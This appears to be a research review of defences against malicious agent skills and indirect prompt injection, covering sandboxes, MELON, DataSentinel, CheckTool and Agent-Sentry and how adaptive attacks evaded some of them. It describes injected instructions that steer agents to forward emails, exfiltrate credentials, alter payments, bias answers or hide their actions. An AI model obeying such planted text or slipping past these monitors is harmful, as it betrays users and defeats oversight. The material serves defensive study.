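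Truong-Le and colleagues also tested existing scanners on the same 140 skills. With a small language model enabled, Cisco's scanner caught 68 malicious skills, the same number as the complete framework, but raised 40 false alarms instead of 5. The framework used both a sandbox and much larger models, so the comparison doesn't show which of them reduced the false alarms. The simplest scanners did even worse. Two that only match patterns raised more alerts, on average, per harmless skill than per malicious one.

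The test included little unfamiliar content because its skills came from the same sources as the development skills, much as in a random split. Truong-Le and colleagues kept exact duplicates in the same set, but near-duplicates could still have ended up in both sets. Half of the malicious skills in the full collection came from *MalSkillBench*, whose real skills include large families by the same publisher.

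The sample is also small, with 95% intervals of 75% to 92% for the detection rate and about 3% to 18% for the false-positive rate. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once, and another run might have gone differently. They didn't independently check 200 of the 300 harmless skills, so a few "false alarms" could be real attacks. They also tested no skills that an attacker had revised to get past the framework.

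### Tool servers instead of skills

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tests a sandbox on another kind of third-party software, the MCP server. These servers provide outside tools to language models through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The sandbox starts the server, sends hostile inputs to its tools and records its system calls. No language model acts on the server's text, so the test is closer to conventional software testing than to the trial of a skill.

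The researchers tested their sandbox on nine servers that other developers had deliberately made vulnerable, each in a different way. The sandbox flagged all nine. Their source-code scanner flagged only the two written in Python. It couldn't analyse the other seven, which were in JavaScript, so most of the gap comes from a missing feature. The result still illustrates an advantage of running software rather than only scanning its code, since the operating system receives the same kinds of request whatever language a program is written in.

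The sandbox flagged all nine flawed servers, but this is very weak evidence of accuracy because Huang and colleagues tested no harmless ones. Their sandbox looks for capabilities, such as writing files or running commands, that many useful servers also need. Five of the nine servers received the same risk score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from planted instructions to outdated software components. The sandbox may have been responding to something that ordinary JavaScript servers also do, in which case it would flag harmless servers just as readily.

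### New text, familiar effects

SkillDetonate caught most malicious skills after their text had changed too much for a scanner to recognise, and it caught 89.3% when they were disguised with another team's method. These results support a limited claim about zero-day injections, that unfamiliar wording was a much smaller obstacle to the sandbox than to the scanners when the sandbox's policies covered the attack's effects.

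None of the studies left a type of harmful effect out of the rules' development and then tested the sandbox on it. SkillDetonate already had a rule against installing programs from untrusted sources, which most of the real skills try to do. Truong-Le and colleagues developed their behaviour patterns, including ones for downloading and running programs and for uploading files, on skills from the same sources as the test skills. A high detection rate in these tests shows that the rules cover common attacks, but not how the sandboxes would respond to an effect that nobody had written a rule for.

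The choice of samples also favoured sandboxes. Ji and colleagues selected 622 real skills that they could run and whose effects they could observe through system calls. Attacks without such effects weren't in the test, so they couldn't lower SkillDetonate's score.

*MalSkillBench* involved a similar selection. To supplement the 703 real skills, its researchers used a language model to write malicious skills for 108 combinations of attack method, harmful behaviour and hiding place. They ran each candidate in a sandbox and kept it only if they could confirm the intended behaviour, allowing up to three revisions after a failure. For instruction-only attacks, they also counted a refusal by the agent as confirmation. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed.

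This check rightly excludes skills that never do anything harmful, and running a skill gives better evidence of harm than a label does. But the check also removes attacks that would have worked with a different agent or in a different environment, and those are the attacks a sandbox is most likely to miss. It passed 94.5% of attacks in code, compared with 75.8% of attacks in instructions alone. Any sandbox tested on the generated skills is tested on attacks that already behaved harmfully in another sandbox. This probably applies to many of the skills that Truong-Le and colleagues took from the benchmark.

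Of the 3,214 generated attacks, 940 aimed to change the agent's role, goals or answers, for example by making it give biased information. These attacks did not show up in the system calls, so the benchmark relied on its language-model judge to confirm them. Such attacks were rare among the real skills, at 12 of 703. One of the 12 dictated how the agent could reply and told it not to explain what it was doing.

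That rarity is a reasonable argument for sandboxes. If most attackers continue to want passwords, files and control of a computer, a sandbox that recognises attempts to get them will catch many injections with unfamiliar text. But attackers could change their aims once sandboxes became common. The argument also applies mainly to skills. None of these four studies measured how often a sandbox catches an injection planted in an email or a web page.

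### Real marketplaces contain few malicious skills

Test sets usually contain about as many malicious skills as harmless ones, or more. *Do Not Mention This to the User* describes a search of two real registries, where malicious skills were rare. In January 2026, the researchers collected 98,380 skills and used fixed patterns and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspects. They ran each suspect several times with different inputs, in an isolated container with fake credentials and a 60-second limit.

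The runs produced at least one warning sign for 762 skills. Two researchers then reviewed the records and code for all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries later removed all 157.

About one in five of the sandbox's alarms was therefore a confirmed attack. Most of the other 605 came from harmless tools that do security-related work, such as credential managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The sandbox raised an alarm for about 15% of the suspicious skills that the researchers didn't confirm as malicious. This is much higher than SkillDetonate's 2%, but a filter had already flagged these skills, and the sandbox sent anything with a warning sign to human reviewers.

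The study can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the 98,380 skills were malicious. It reports 99.6% precision (the share of alarms that were correct) on a separate set of 300 skills. But the process was almost certain to do well on that set, because the malicious half came from the 157 skills it had already confirmed as malicious, and the harmless half came from skills that its first filter hadn't flagged.

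The 157 confirmed malicious skills were 0.16% of the total. A single publisher was responsible for 85 of them, so the share could vary widely between marketplaces. The 0.16% figure is probably too low. When the researchers reviewed 413 of the suspects they hadn't confirmed, they judged, without seeing the harmful behaviour occur, that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that the run hadn't set off. If that judgement is right and the sample is representative, there could be about 3,850 more malicious skills, which would raise the share to about 4%.

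Suppose 160 of the 100,000 skills in a marketplace are malicious, matching the confirmed share of 0.16%. A sandbox with SkillDetonate's detection rate of 87% on real skills would catch about 139 of them and miss 21. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it would also flag about 2,000 of the 99,840 harmless skills. About 6.5% of its alarms, or one in 15, would be genuine.

In general, if *m* is the malicious share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

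*d*·*m* / (*d*·*m* + *f*·(1 − *m*)).

The table shows the same calculation for the framework from Truong-Le and colleagues and for four scanners that *MalSkillBench* tested on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Malicious skills caught, out of 160 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 87% | 2% | 139 | 2,000 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' framework | 85% | 8.3% | 136 | 8,300 |
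| Sentry scanner with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 157 | 23,400 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 139 | 15,500 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 46 | 2,000 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 35 | 100 |

SkillDetonate's apparent advantage over the scanners may partly reflect the different skills they were tested on. It caught as high a share of attacks as AI-Infra-Guard, with about an eighth of the false alarm rate. But the harmless skills in *MalSkillBench* were among the most downloaded on ClawHub, and popular skills may do more things that look suspicious than SkillJect's harmless examples. A fair comparison would run SkillDetonate on the same 4,000 skills as the scanners, which would take one machine about a week at 153 seconds each.

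That test would also narrow the largest uncertainty in the calculation, which is SkillDetonate's false-positive rate. The interval for that rate runs from 0.4% to 5.7%, or about 400 to 5,700 false alarms. For half the alarms to be genuine, the rate would have to be about 0.14%, or one false alarm per 700 harmless skills. To show with 95% confidence that a sandbox was that accurate, a tester would need to run about 2,150 harmless skills without a false alarm.

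A higher share of malicious skills would make more of the alarms genuine, but only if the sandbox could trigger the attacks. The possible 3,850 dormant skills wouldn't add genuine alarms, because their attacks didn't appear when the researchers ran them.

The false alarms are easier to manage if a marketplace tests skills as they arrive. *MalSkillBench* reports that submissions to major platforms rose to more than 500 a day. At 500 a day and the same rates, a sandbox would raise about ten false alarms a day and catch roughly two malicious skills every three days, few enough for a small team to review.

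## Behavioural checks while an agent is working

An agent that handles email or browses the web reads new text at almost every step of a task. Ji and colleagues' sandbox takes about two and a half minutes to run a skill. A user can accept that delay before installing a skill, but not for every message in an inbox.

Some defenders therefore use faster checks that work during the task. These either show the suspect text to a language model and watch how it reacts, or examine each action the agent proposes before a tool carries it out. In published tests, they stop nearly all attacks whose text stays the same. But researchers tested two of these checks against attackers who revised their text, and the attackers got past both. All of these checks can also block harmless tasks in which the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document.

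### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection uses a model's weakness for planted instructions as a sensor. The defender generates a random key, tells a language model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the suspect text. If the reply contains the key, the text goes on to the agent. If the key is missing, something in the text has probably distracted the model, and the defender flags it. For a detection model *g*, a detection instruction *s* and a key *k*, the rule is to flag the text *x* when

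*k* ∉ *g*(*s* + *x*).

When the detection model reads an ordinary newsletter, its reply should contain the key. If the newsletter contains a planted request for a poem, the model may write the poem and leave out the key. The defender doesn't need to have seen the request before, and the model can't do harm by obeying the request because it only writes text.

The method fails if the detection model ignores a planted line that the agent's own model would obey. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found that, with an ordinary detection model, the method missed up to 21% of attacks whose wording an algorithm had optimised. It also flagged up to 10% of clean texts, depending on the user's task.

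### How DataSentinel trains its detection model

Developers usually train models to resist injections. DataSentinel does the opposite to its detection model, because a model that obeys planted instructions more readily is more likely to lose the key. The training alternates between two steps:

1. A program plays the attacker. It searches for wording that gets the agent's model to carry out a planted task while the detection model still repeats the key.
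2. The developers adjust the detection model so that it loses the key on these texts but still repeats it on clean ones.

This is a minimax problem, in which one side minimises a quantity that the other side maximises:

min_g { mean of max_x′ [ −ℓ(k, g(x′)) − α·ℓ(y, f(x′)) ] + β · mean of ℓ(k, g(x)) }

In this formula, g is the detection model, f is the agent's model, x is a clean text and x′ is a text with an injection. The loss ℓ is small when a model's output is close to its target, which is the key k for g and the attacker's chosen answer y for f. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms. The simulated attacker chooses x′ to make both losses inside the square brackets small. The developers then change g so that the loss for the key is large on x′ and small on x.

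Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarisation. Each task could be the user's or the attacker's, and they used nine attack methods to produce 35,700 injected texts. In the main test, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 1% of the attacks for any combination of attack method and attacker's task. Across all experiments with existing attacks, the highest miss rate was 7%.

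These figures come from language tasks such as labelling text messages as spam, not from agents that call tools. DataSentinel also does worse when the attacker tries to make the model get the user's own task wrong. Suppose a user asks whether a product review is positive, and an attacker has reworded a negative review to mislead the model. The review contains no separate instruction, so the detection model may still output its key and the attack would be missed.

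### CheckTool

A planted instruction often aims to make an agent call a tool, so a defender can test whether a tool output has that effect. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a check called CheckTool, which shows a tool output to a model without the user's task. If the model doesn't try to call a tool, CheckTool passes the output to the agent. If the model does try, the defender can reject the output or ask the model to remove the passage that prompted the call.

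CheckTool is meant for cases where its companion filter, ParseData, may miss an injection. When the agent decides to use a tool, ParseData uses a model to determine what data to expect, in what format and within what limits, and then passes on only the data that fits. For example, an agent looking up a colleague's email address should never receive a sentence planted in the "notes" field of the contact list. But an agent that has to summarise an email needs the whole text, so ParseData may let an injection through.

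Yu and colleagues tested the two together on AgentDojo, with three models and three fixed attack templates. The average attack success rate was below 1%. Between 0.2 and 1 attacks succeeded for every 100 user tasks completed, compared with 3 to 6 for the safest other defence in the comparison. The combined result doesn't show how much of the protection came from CheckTool.

CheckTool can also stop attacks that would have failed anyway, because a model with nothing else to do may follow a planted line that the agent would have ignored while working on the user's task. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers a test of this kind and rejects it for that reason. The MELON system interrupts the agent only when the agent is about to follow the planted line.

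### MELON

MELON compares two runs of the same agent. The real run has the user's task, while the masked run has a neutral task but the same tool outputs. If a planted instruction has taken over the agent, the agent's next action depends mainly on that instruction, so the same action should appear in both runs. If the agent is still following the user's task, its next action depends on that task and shouldn't appear in the masked run.

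After *t* steps, the real run consists of the user's task T, the agent's actions A₁ to A_t and the tool outputs O₁ to O_t. The masking function M turns these into the input for the masked run:

M(T, A₁…A_t, O₁…O_t) = (T_f, ∅, O₁ + … + O_t).

It deletes the agent's earlier actions, joins the tool outputs into one block, and replaces the user's task with a neutral task of summarising the content and following any instructions in it. Zhu and colleagues found that if they removed the user's task without replacing it, the model might invent plausible tool calls, which could match those in the real run by accident.

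The masked run often gets to the planted instruction first, because it has no other work to do. MELON therefore saves every tool call from the masked run in a cache and compares each new call in the real run with the whole cache. It converts each call into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and calculates the similarity between a real call *c* and a cached call *h* as

sim(c, h) = φ(c)·φ(h) / (|φ(c)|·|φ(h)|),

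where φ(c) and φ(h) are the two lists. If the similarity exceeds 0.8, MELON stops the agent before the tool carries out the call. For emails, it compares only the recipients, since the same theft could have a different subject line in each run. For payments, it compares the recipient and the amount.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the time of Friday's meeting in an email and add it to the calendar. The email also contains a planted instruction to forward the message to a stranger.

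| Stage | Real run | Masked run | MELON's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has read the email | Proposes a calendar entry | Proposes an email to the stranger | Saves the masked call and allows the calendar entry, which doesn't match it |
| The calendar tool has confirmed the entry | Proposes an email to the stranger | Writes a summary | Finds the match in the cache and stops the agent |

Without the cache, MELON would have compared the second real call only with the summary and missed the attack. If the agent had ignored the planted line, it would not have proposed the second email in the real run, and the user's task would have finished normally.

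### MELON's results and costs

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a user task with an attack, using four fixed attack templates. They also tested MELON-Aug, a version that repeats the user's request after each tool output to keep the agent on task. The last two columns are averages over the four templates.

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
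|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | MELON | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | MELON-Aug | 76.3% | 68.7% | 0.3% |
| o3-mini | None | 57.7% | 46.5% | 15.8% |
| o3-mini | MELON | 50.5% | 36.3% | 1.0% |
| o3-mini | MELON-Aug | 55.7% | 37.3% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 74.9% | 54.7% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MELON | 63.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MELON-Aug | 67.0% | 52.9% | 0.7% |

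MELON stopped nearly all the attacks on every model, but it lowered the agents' task completion rate by 7 to 12 percentage points when there was no attack. Repeating the user's request recovered part of this loss. In the same test, a text classifier from Protect AI lowered the completion rate far more, to 38.1% for GPT-4o when there was no attack.

Most of the evidence for GPT-4o comes from one attack template, since the other three succeeded in less than 6% of cases even without a defence. MELON cut the success rate of that one template from 51.0% to 1.0%, but the share of user tasks completed under that attack also fell, from 54.1% to 32.9%.

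Comparing only tool calls was essential. Also comparing the text that accompanies each call raised the fourth template's success rate to 17.3%, because an agent can describe the same action differently in the two runs. Removing the cache raised the rate only to 1.8%. Any threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 kept it near 1%.

Wang and colleagues tested MELON independently on GPT-4o-mini and found that the second run raised the agent's running time to 192% of normal and its input tokens to 213%. That running time is slow for a conversation but much faster than a separate sandbox run for each email.

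MELON also misses attacks that don't need a tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that it missed, and 48 of them worked through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. In most of the others, the two runs called different tools, often because the real run already had information that the masked run tried to look up again.

Wang and colleagues also found that MELON stopped almost all attacks that switch the agent to a different action, but helped little against attacks that corrupt a detail of the requested action or the reasoning behind it. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill on which an attacker has changed the account number. The agent makes the payment because the user asked for it, so the masked run may not propose a matching call.

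### The "provable" claim

The full title of the MELON paper describes it as a "provable" defence. The proof concerns an extended version that makes *n* masked runs, each with a different neutral task, and flags an action if the average similarity exceeds a threshold θ. Let μ_B be the expected similarity for harmless actions and μ_V the expected similarity for malicious ones. If μ_B < θ < μ_V, the error rates have these limits:

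false-positive rate ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ_B)²)

miss rate ≤ exp(−2n(μ_V − θ)²)

For example, with μ_B = 0.3, θ = 0.5, μ_V = 0.7 and 100 masked runs, both limits are exp(−8), or about 0.034%. Zhu and colleagues report 0.018%, which doesn't match their formula. A hundred masked runs would be impractical for most agents. With a single masked run, as in the main tests, both limits are 92%, which guarantees almost nothing.

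The proof also treats the masked runs as independent, although they use the same model and the same tool outputs and could easily fail together. More importantly, it assumes that malicious actions have an expected similarity above the threshold, which comes close to assuming that the detector works. An attacker would look for text that brings the similarity below the threshold. If they found it, extra masked runs would make a miss more likely, because the average would fall below the threshold more reliably.

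### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) checks an agent's actions without running the agent a second time. Sequeira and Iqbal observe that an agent built for one purpose, such as handling email, tends to repeat the same patterns of work. Their system learns from earlier runs which sequences of actions are normal and where the values in each action usually come from.

A value's provenance is where it came from. If an agent is about to send an email, it may have taken the recipient's address from the user's request or address book, both of which Agent-Sentry treats as trusted. If the address came from the body of an incoming message, a stranger may have chosen it. The agent itself reports where each value came from, and Agent-Sentry checks these reports against the text the agent has read.

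Each proposed action goes through up to three checks:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that the action is malicious. Its 17 inputs include the preceding actions and the share of values from untrusted sources. It allows the action below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and otherwise passes it on.
2. A list of values from earlier harmless runs settles some of the remaining cases. Agent-Sentry allows the action if its important values are on the list and came from trusted sources.
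3. A language model judges the rest by comparing the action with the user's request and short excerpts from any untrusted source.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a calendar event, but a planted line tells it to email a colleague. Other tasks have legitimate reasons to email that colleague, so a list of permitted recipients would either let the attack through or block normal messages. Agent-Sentry detects that the address came from an untrusted tool output and sends the case to the judge. The judge should block the email because the user never asked for one.

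The classifier doesn't use the wording of the injected text, so new phrasing should have little effect on detection. In one test, Agent-Sentry blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of attacks with each of three injection templates. The templates were fixed, and the attacks had already succeeded against the undefended agent.

#### Familiar and unfamiliar work

Sequeira and Iqbal report in their abstract that Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of successful injections and allows 95.1% of harmless runs. Those figures come from a version that uses hand-written detectors instead of the classifier. The researchers fitted and tested the detectors on the same runs to match rival systems whose rules cover the whole benchmark, so the figures don't measure performance on unfamiliar runs. The table adds results for runs left out of the fitting. The runs came from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a related benchmark with more open-ended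 tasks.

| Version | Runs used for fitting | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written detectors | The test runs themselves | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Hand-written detectors | Other runs from the same benchmarks | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Hand-written detectors | A separate collection | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Classifier | Other runs from the same benchmarks, plus a tenth of the separate collection | 91.2% | 69.1% |
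| Classifier | A separate collection | 90.9% | 64.4% |

The share of attacks blocked hardly changes, but the share of harmless runs allowed falls from 95.1% to as low as 64.4%. A system that learns the limits of normal behaviour tends to flag anything unfamiliar, which helps against zero-day injections but also hinders users who ask for something new. The test had only 126 harmless runs across seven agents, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

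The researchers generated the separate collection themselves, as a benchmark of 3,299 harmless and 2,081 malicious runs. They fitted and tested the classifier version of Agent-Sentry on different parts of it, and it blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. The malicious runs reuse the 63 planted tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, so they contain far fewer than 2,081 different goals.

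The learned checks saved time but didn't clearly improve accuracy. With a carefully tuned prompt, the language-model judge alone blocked 95.4% of the attacks in the same collection and allowed 98.0% of the harmless runs. But it added about 2.4 seconds per run, compared with 0.07 seconds for the complete system, which sent 3.1% of actions to the judge. Sequeira and Iqbal also consider a judge alone fragile because attackers can mislead it.

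### When the user says "do what this email asks"

An instruction in an email is an attack if it goes against the user's wishes, but the user may have wanted the agent to follow it. Each check looks for a sign that usually distinguishes attacks from legitimate requests, but a legitimate request can produce the same sign.

| Check | Assumption | Harmless request that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection, including DataSentinel | Harmless text doesn't distract a model from its key | "Do what this email asks" |
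| CheckTool | Harmless text doesn't prompt a tool call on its own | "Accept the invitation in this email and follow its instructions" |
| MELON | An action that appears without the user's task comes from an attacker | "Do everything on my online to-do list" |
| Agent-Sentry | Harmless work resembles earlier work, with important values from trusted sources | "Pay this new supplier using the details in the invoice" |

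Known-answer detection and CheckTool are the most exposed because they don't use the user's request. If a manager's email asks for two files, either check may give the same result whether or not the user has told the agent to send them.

MELON stopped GPT-4o on 9 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks when there was no attack. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to act on instructions from an outside source. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill included instructions to make a bank transfer. The agent proposed the same transfer in the masked run, so MELON flagged it.

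Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks rather than errors, because the user has let the agent follow instructions that nobody has verified. They have a point, since a user who says "pay the bill" may not have seen the account number. But the user still wanted the bill paid, and stopping such tasks makes the agent less useful. Asking the user to confirm the recipient and the amount would be better.

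Agent-Sentry can sometimes avoid this problem because its judge reads the user's request. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from a file, the judge can allow a new account number that appears in the ordinary part of the invoice, and should block one that appears in a separate instruction to use a different account. But Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the judge won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

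Many other defences have the same problem. Of the 41 published defences that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 34 couldn't support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it has read. Most benchmarks contain few such tasks, so they make these defences look less disruptive than they would be in practice.

### Attacks revised against these checks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, including DataSentinel and MELON, against adaptive attacks. For DataSentinel, the researchers used two tasks from its original tests, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The user asked for one, and the attacker tried to make the model do the other. The attacks got past DataSentinel in every case, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have without a defence.

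DataSentinel's developers trained it against simulated adaptive attacks, but that didn't protect it from the new ones, which came from a different search method. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM (2025)* reports a structural weakness in known-answer detection that would also affect other versions of the method.

MELON also failed. In its developers' test on Llama-3.3-70B, fixed attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time. Nasr and colleagues used an automated search to revise attacks on the same model. The attack success rate reached 76% when the search had no information about how MELON worked and 95% when it had full information. Human attackers found another 69 successful injections.

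The successful attacks affected the real run without producing a matching action in the masked run. MELON depends on a planted instruction having much the same effect in both runs, but Ye and colleagues found that a model's response to a command can vary greatly with the surrounding text. Injections triggered by a user's remark may cause a similar problem, because the masked run leaves out the user's messages.

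Keeping the neutral task secret or changing it regularly would make it harder for an attacker to prepare for the masked run. But this wouldn't be enough, since the 76% success rate didn't depend on knowing the neutral task.

The published results for CheckTool and Agent-Sentry come from fixed attack templates, so they don't show how either would perform against an attacker who kept revising the text. But rewording a planted line doesn't change where a recipient's address came from, so to get past Agent-Sentry, the attacker would have to make the action itself look like normal work or get the agent to misreport its sources.

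## What a sandbox run fails to observe

A behavioural sandbox can detect only what happens during a run. If a skill's harmful instruction never takes effect, or if it harms the user without touching a file or a network connection, the record may look just like a harmless skill's.

### Why SkillDetonate missed real malicious skills

Ji and colleagues ran 622 real malicious skills through SkillDetonate and looked for the cause of every miss. The published detection rates imply 77 misses for the original skills, 101 for the obfuscated versions and 59 for the packed ones.

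In most of these cases, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it. For example, it might skip a step that told it to download and run a program, or decide that a condition in the instructions didn't apply. In other cases, the skill depended on something the sandbox lacked, such as an account, an access key or a server that the attacker had since shut down, so the attack did nothing. A few runs exceeded the 15-minute time limit.

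Ji and colleagues conclude that SkillDetonate reliably judges the agent's actions, and that the difficulty is getting the agent to take any harmful ones. Their evidence supports this only for skills whose harm shows up in system calls, since they tested no others.

A miss of the first kind is harmless if the user's own agent also ignores the instruction. But the user may have a different model, or give the agent a task that makes the instruction seem more reasonable. How the instruction is presented may also matter. SkillDetonate caught 18 more attacks in the packed skills than in the originals, though the attacks were the same. It feeds unpacked instructions back to the agent to act on, which may have made the agent more likely to obey, although some of the difference could be chance.

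Time limits can matter much more than they did for SkillDetonate. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) logged the commands agents ran in 5,629 test runs and confirmed that a malicious payload had executed in only one. The researchers attribute this to their test setup, not to caution by the agents. The sandbox restricted changes to files, and each run ended after two minutes, typically after the agent had announced the command but before it had finished running it. The researchers therefore counted the announcement as a successful attack and recorded the absence of a command as "no evidence observed". A sandbox that required a completed command would have had evidence from only one of these runs.

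### Path coverage

Path coverage is the share of a piece of content's possible behaviours that a test run triggers. *Skill Coverage* (2026) proposes measuring it for a skill's documented behaviours by rewriting the skill's instructions as statements of the form "when this happens, the agent shall do that". A run covers a statement only if the "when" part occurs, so loading the skill isn't enough. For example, if a skill tells the agent to use formulas for calculated values in a spreadsheet, a run covers that instruction only if the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet.

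This measure can reveal that a clean run tested very little. But a high score wouldn't show that a skill is safe, because an attacker doesn't have to document what a bundled script does.

Repeating a run helps if the agent sometimes follows the malicious instruction and sometimes doesn't. If the attack occurs with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

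1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 30%, the chance of seeing the attack at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The table shows how quickly the testing time rises for less likely attacks, based on SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds per run.

| Chance of the attack in one run | Chance of seeing it in five runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Time for those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 9 | 23 minutes |
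| 10% | 41% | 29 | 74 minutes |
| 3% | 14% | 99 | 4.2 hours |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough | No limit |

The last row applies when the sandbox lacks the attack's trigger. An instruction that activates only when the user mentions an invoice will never take effect if the tester's tasks don't mention one. The trigger-based injections that DeFuse looks for work this way, and most of the unconfirmed suspects reviewed in *Do Not Mention This to the User* may too.

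An average attack rate of 30% can also be misleading. Suppose a tester runs 100 malicious skills once each and sees 30 attacks. If every skill attacks in 30% of runs, five runs each should expose about 83 of them. But if 30 skills always attack and the other 70 never attack in that sandbox, five runs each will expose only those 30. The tester can't tell these cases apart without repeating some of the runs.

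Extra runs can also cause more false alarms. If a harmless skill had an independent 2% chance of setting off an alarm in each run, it would have about a 9.6% chance of setting off at least one in five runs. The increase would be smaller if the same few harmless skills set off the alarm every time.

Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that a single run doesn't establish complete coverage, and that a run without malicious behaviour isn't enough evidence that a skill is harmless.

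### Ordinary malware sandboxes

Sandboxes for ordinary malware often record very little, even though they don't need an agent to cooperate. In *What Malware Actually Does*, Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026) submitted 6,835 malicious Windows programs from 37 families and 1,212 harmless programs to CAPE, an open-source sandbox.

To give the malware a suitable environment, the researchers switched off Microsoft's antivirus software, left the internet connection on and installed an older software component that some of the malware families needed. They restored the machine to the same clean state after each run.

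The researchers then turned each record into a graph of processes, files, registry keys (stored Windows settings), network addresses and API functions (services that a program requests from Windows). They called a graph "rich" if it contained at least two different API functions. Meeting this low threshold shows that the sandbox recorded some of the program's activity, but not that the activity was harmful.

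| Malware family | Programs with a rich graph | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vidar | 61 of 65 | 94% |
| Formbook | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| njRAT | 47 of 54 | 87% |
| XWorm | 51 of 76 | 67% |
| NanoCore | 93 of 205 | 45% |
| AsyncRAT | 91 of 244 | 37% |
| DCRat | 73 of 263 | 28% |
| Phorpiex | 0 of 200 | 0% |

Across all families, 1,793 of the 6,835 malicious programs (26%) produced a rich graph. The Phorpiex programs stopped within seconds, after briefly checking their environment. Malicious content can behave differently under test than on a user's computer.

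Andam and colleagues trained a classifier on some of the rich graphs and tested it on others. It caught 264 of 269 malicious programs, or 98%, and wrongly flagged 16 of 109 harmless ones. But the test left out every program without a rich graph. If the classifier kept its 98% rate on all 1,793 rich graphs and every other malicious program went undetected, it would catch only about 26% of the malicious programs submitted.

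In this collection, 40% of the harmless programs also failed to produce a rich graph, so treating a nearly empty record as suspicious in itself would raise far too many false alarms.

These percentages depend heavily on the sandbox and the sample. Andam and colleagues cite another study that found suspicious activity in 95% of its malware samples. Their own results don't provide an estimate for agent skills, which run on different systems and fail for different reasons, but do show that a detection rate can look excellent when it leaves out content that did nothing during the test.

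### No detector can be right about every program

Malware detection also has a theoretical limit. Ji and colleagues cite Fred Cohen's 1987 paper on computer viruses for the result that perfect detection is undecidable, meaning no procedure can give the right answer for every possible program.

The usual argument that a perfect detector can't exist is a proof by contradiction. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, then does harm if the verdict is "safe" and stops without doing harm if the verdict is "malicious". The detector would be wrong about this program whichever verdict it gave.

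This result rules out a detector that always reaches a correct verdict of "malicious" or "safe". It applies to detectors that read content and to those that run it. But it doesn't limit the share of real attacks a detector can catch, because the skills attackers actually write are a tiny part of all possible programs. A detector could also avoid misses by flagging everything it can't prove safe, though this would cause many false alarms. Or it can return "inconclusive", as Zhao and colleagues do when a run doesn't reach the suspicious step.

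The theory doesn't explain SkillDetonate's misses, which came from the agent's choices, missing resources and time limits. Practical limits on testing take effect much sooner than theoretical ones. Suppose a skill's behaviour depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a certain file exists. Testing all 1,024 combinations for 153 seconds each would take about 44 hours. With 20 conditions, it would take about five years. A tester rarely needs every combination, since one run that shows a theft is enough to reject a skill. But no realistic number of clean runs can rule out a theft under untested conditions.

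### Harms that leave no suspicious system call

Better coverage won't help if the attack succeeds during the sandbox run without producing an event that the sensors recognise. Suppose an agent summarises ten reviews of a vacuum cleaner, and a planted instruction makes it leave out the complaints. The agent still opens the reviews, contacts the model provider and returns a few paragraphs of text, as it would for an honest summary.

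A sandbox can also miss an attack that makes an agent give a false answer. If the agent gives the wrong dose for a medicine, no secret leaves the computer and no file changes. Taint tracking has nothing to follow because the harm comes from the user believing the answer. The sandbox could save the answer and have another model judge it, but that model would need the correct dose or a reliable source. To judge a summary of vacuum cleaner reviews, it would need to read the reviews and decide what a fair summary should include.

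An attack can also delay the harm until after the run, as the package-steering skills in *Trust Me, Import This* do. The agent writes working code that uses the attacker's package, and if the user later installs that package, the attacker's code could run on their computer. During the test, the agent may only write the package's name in a file, which is normal in programming.

The researchers measured how often the chosen package appeared in the agent's code, installation commands or lists of required packages. Across five models, the rate was between 35% and 100% for programming requests written by a language model. It was between 21% and 62% for questions drawn from the most popular of all time on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The researchers used harmless packages and measured only the recommendations, so these figures aren't rates of theft or damage.

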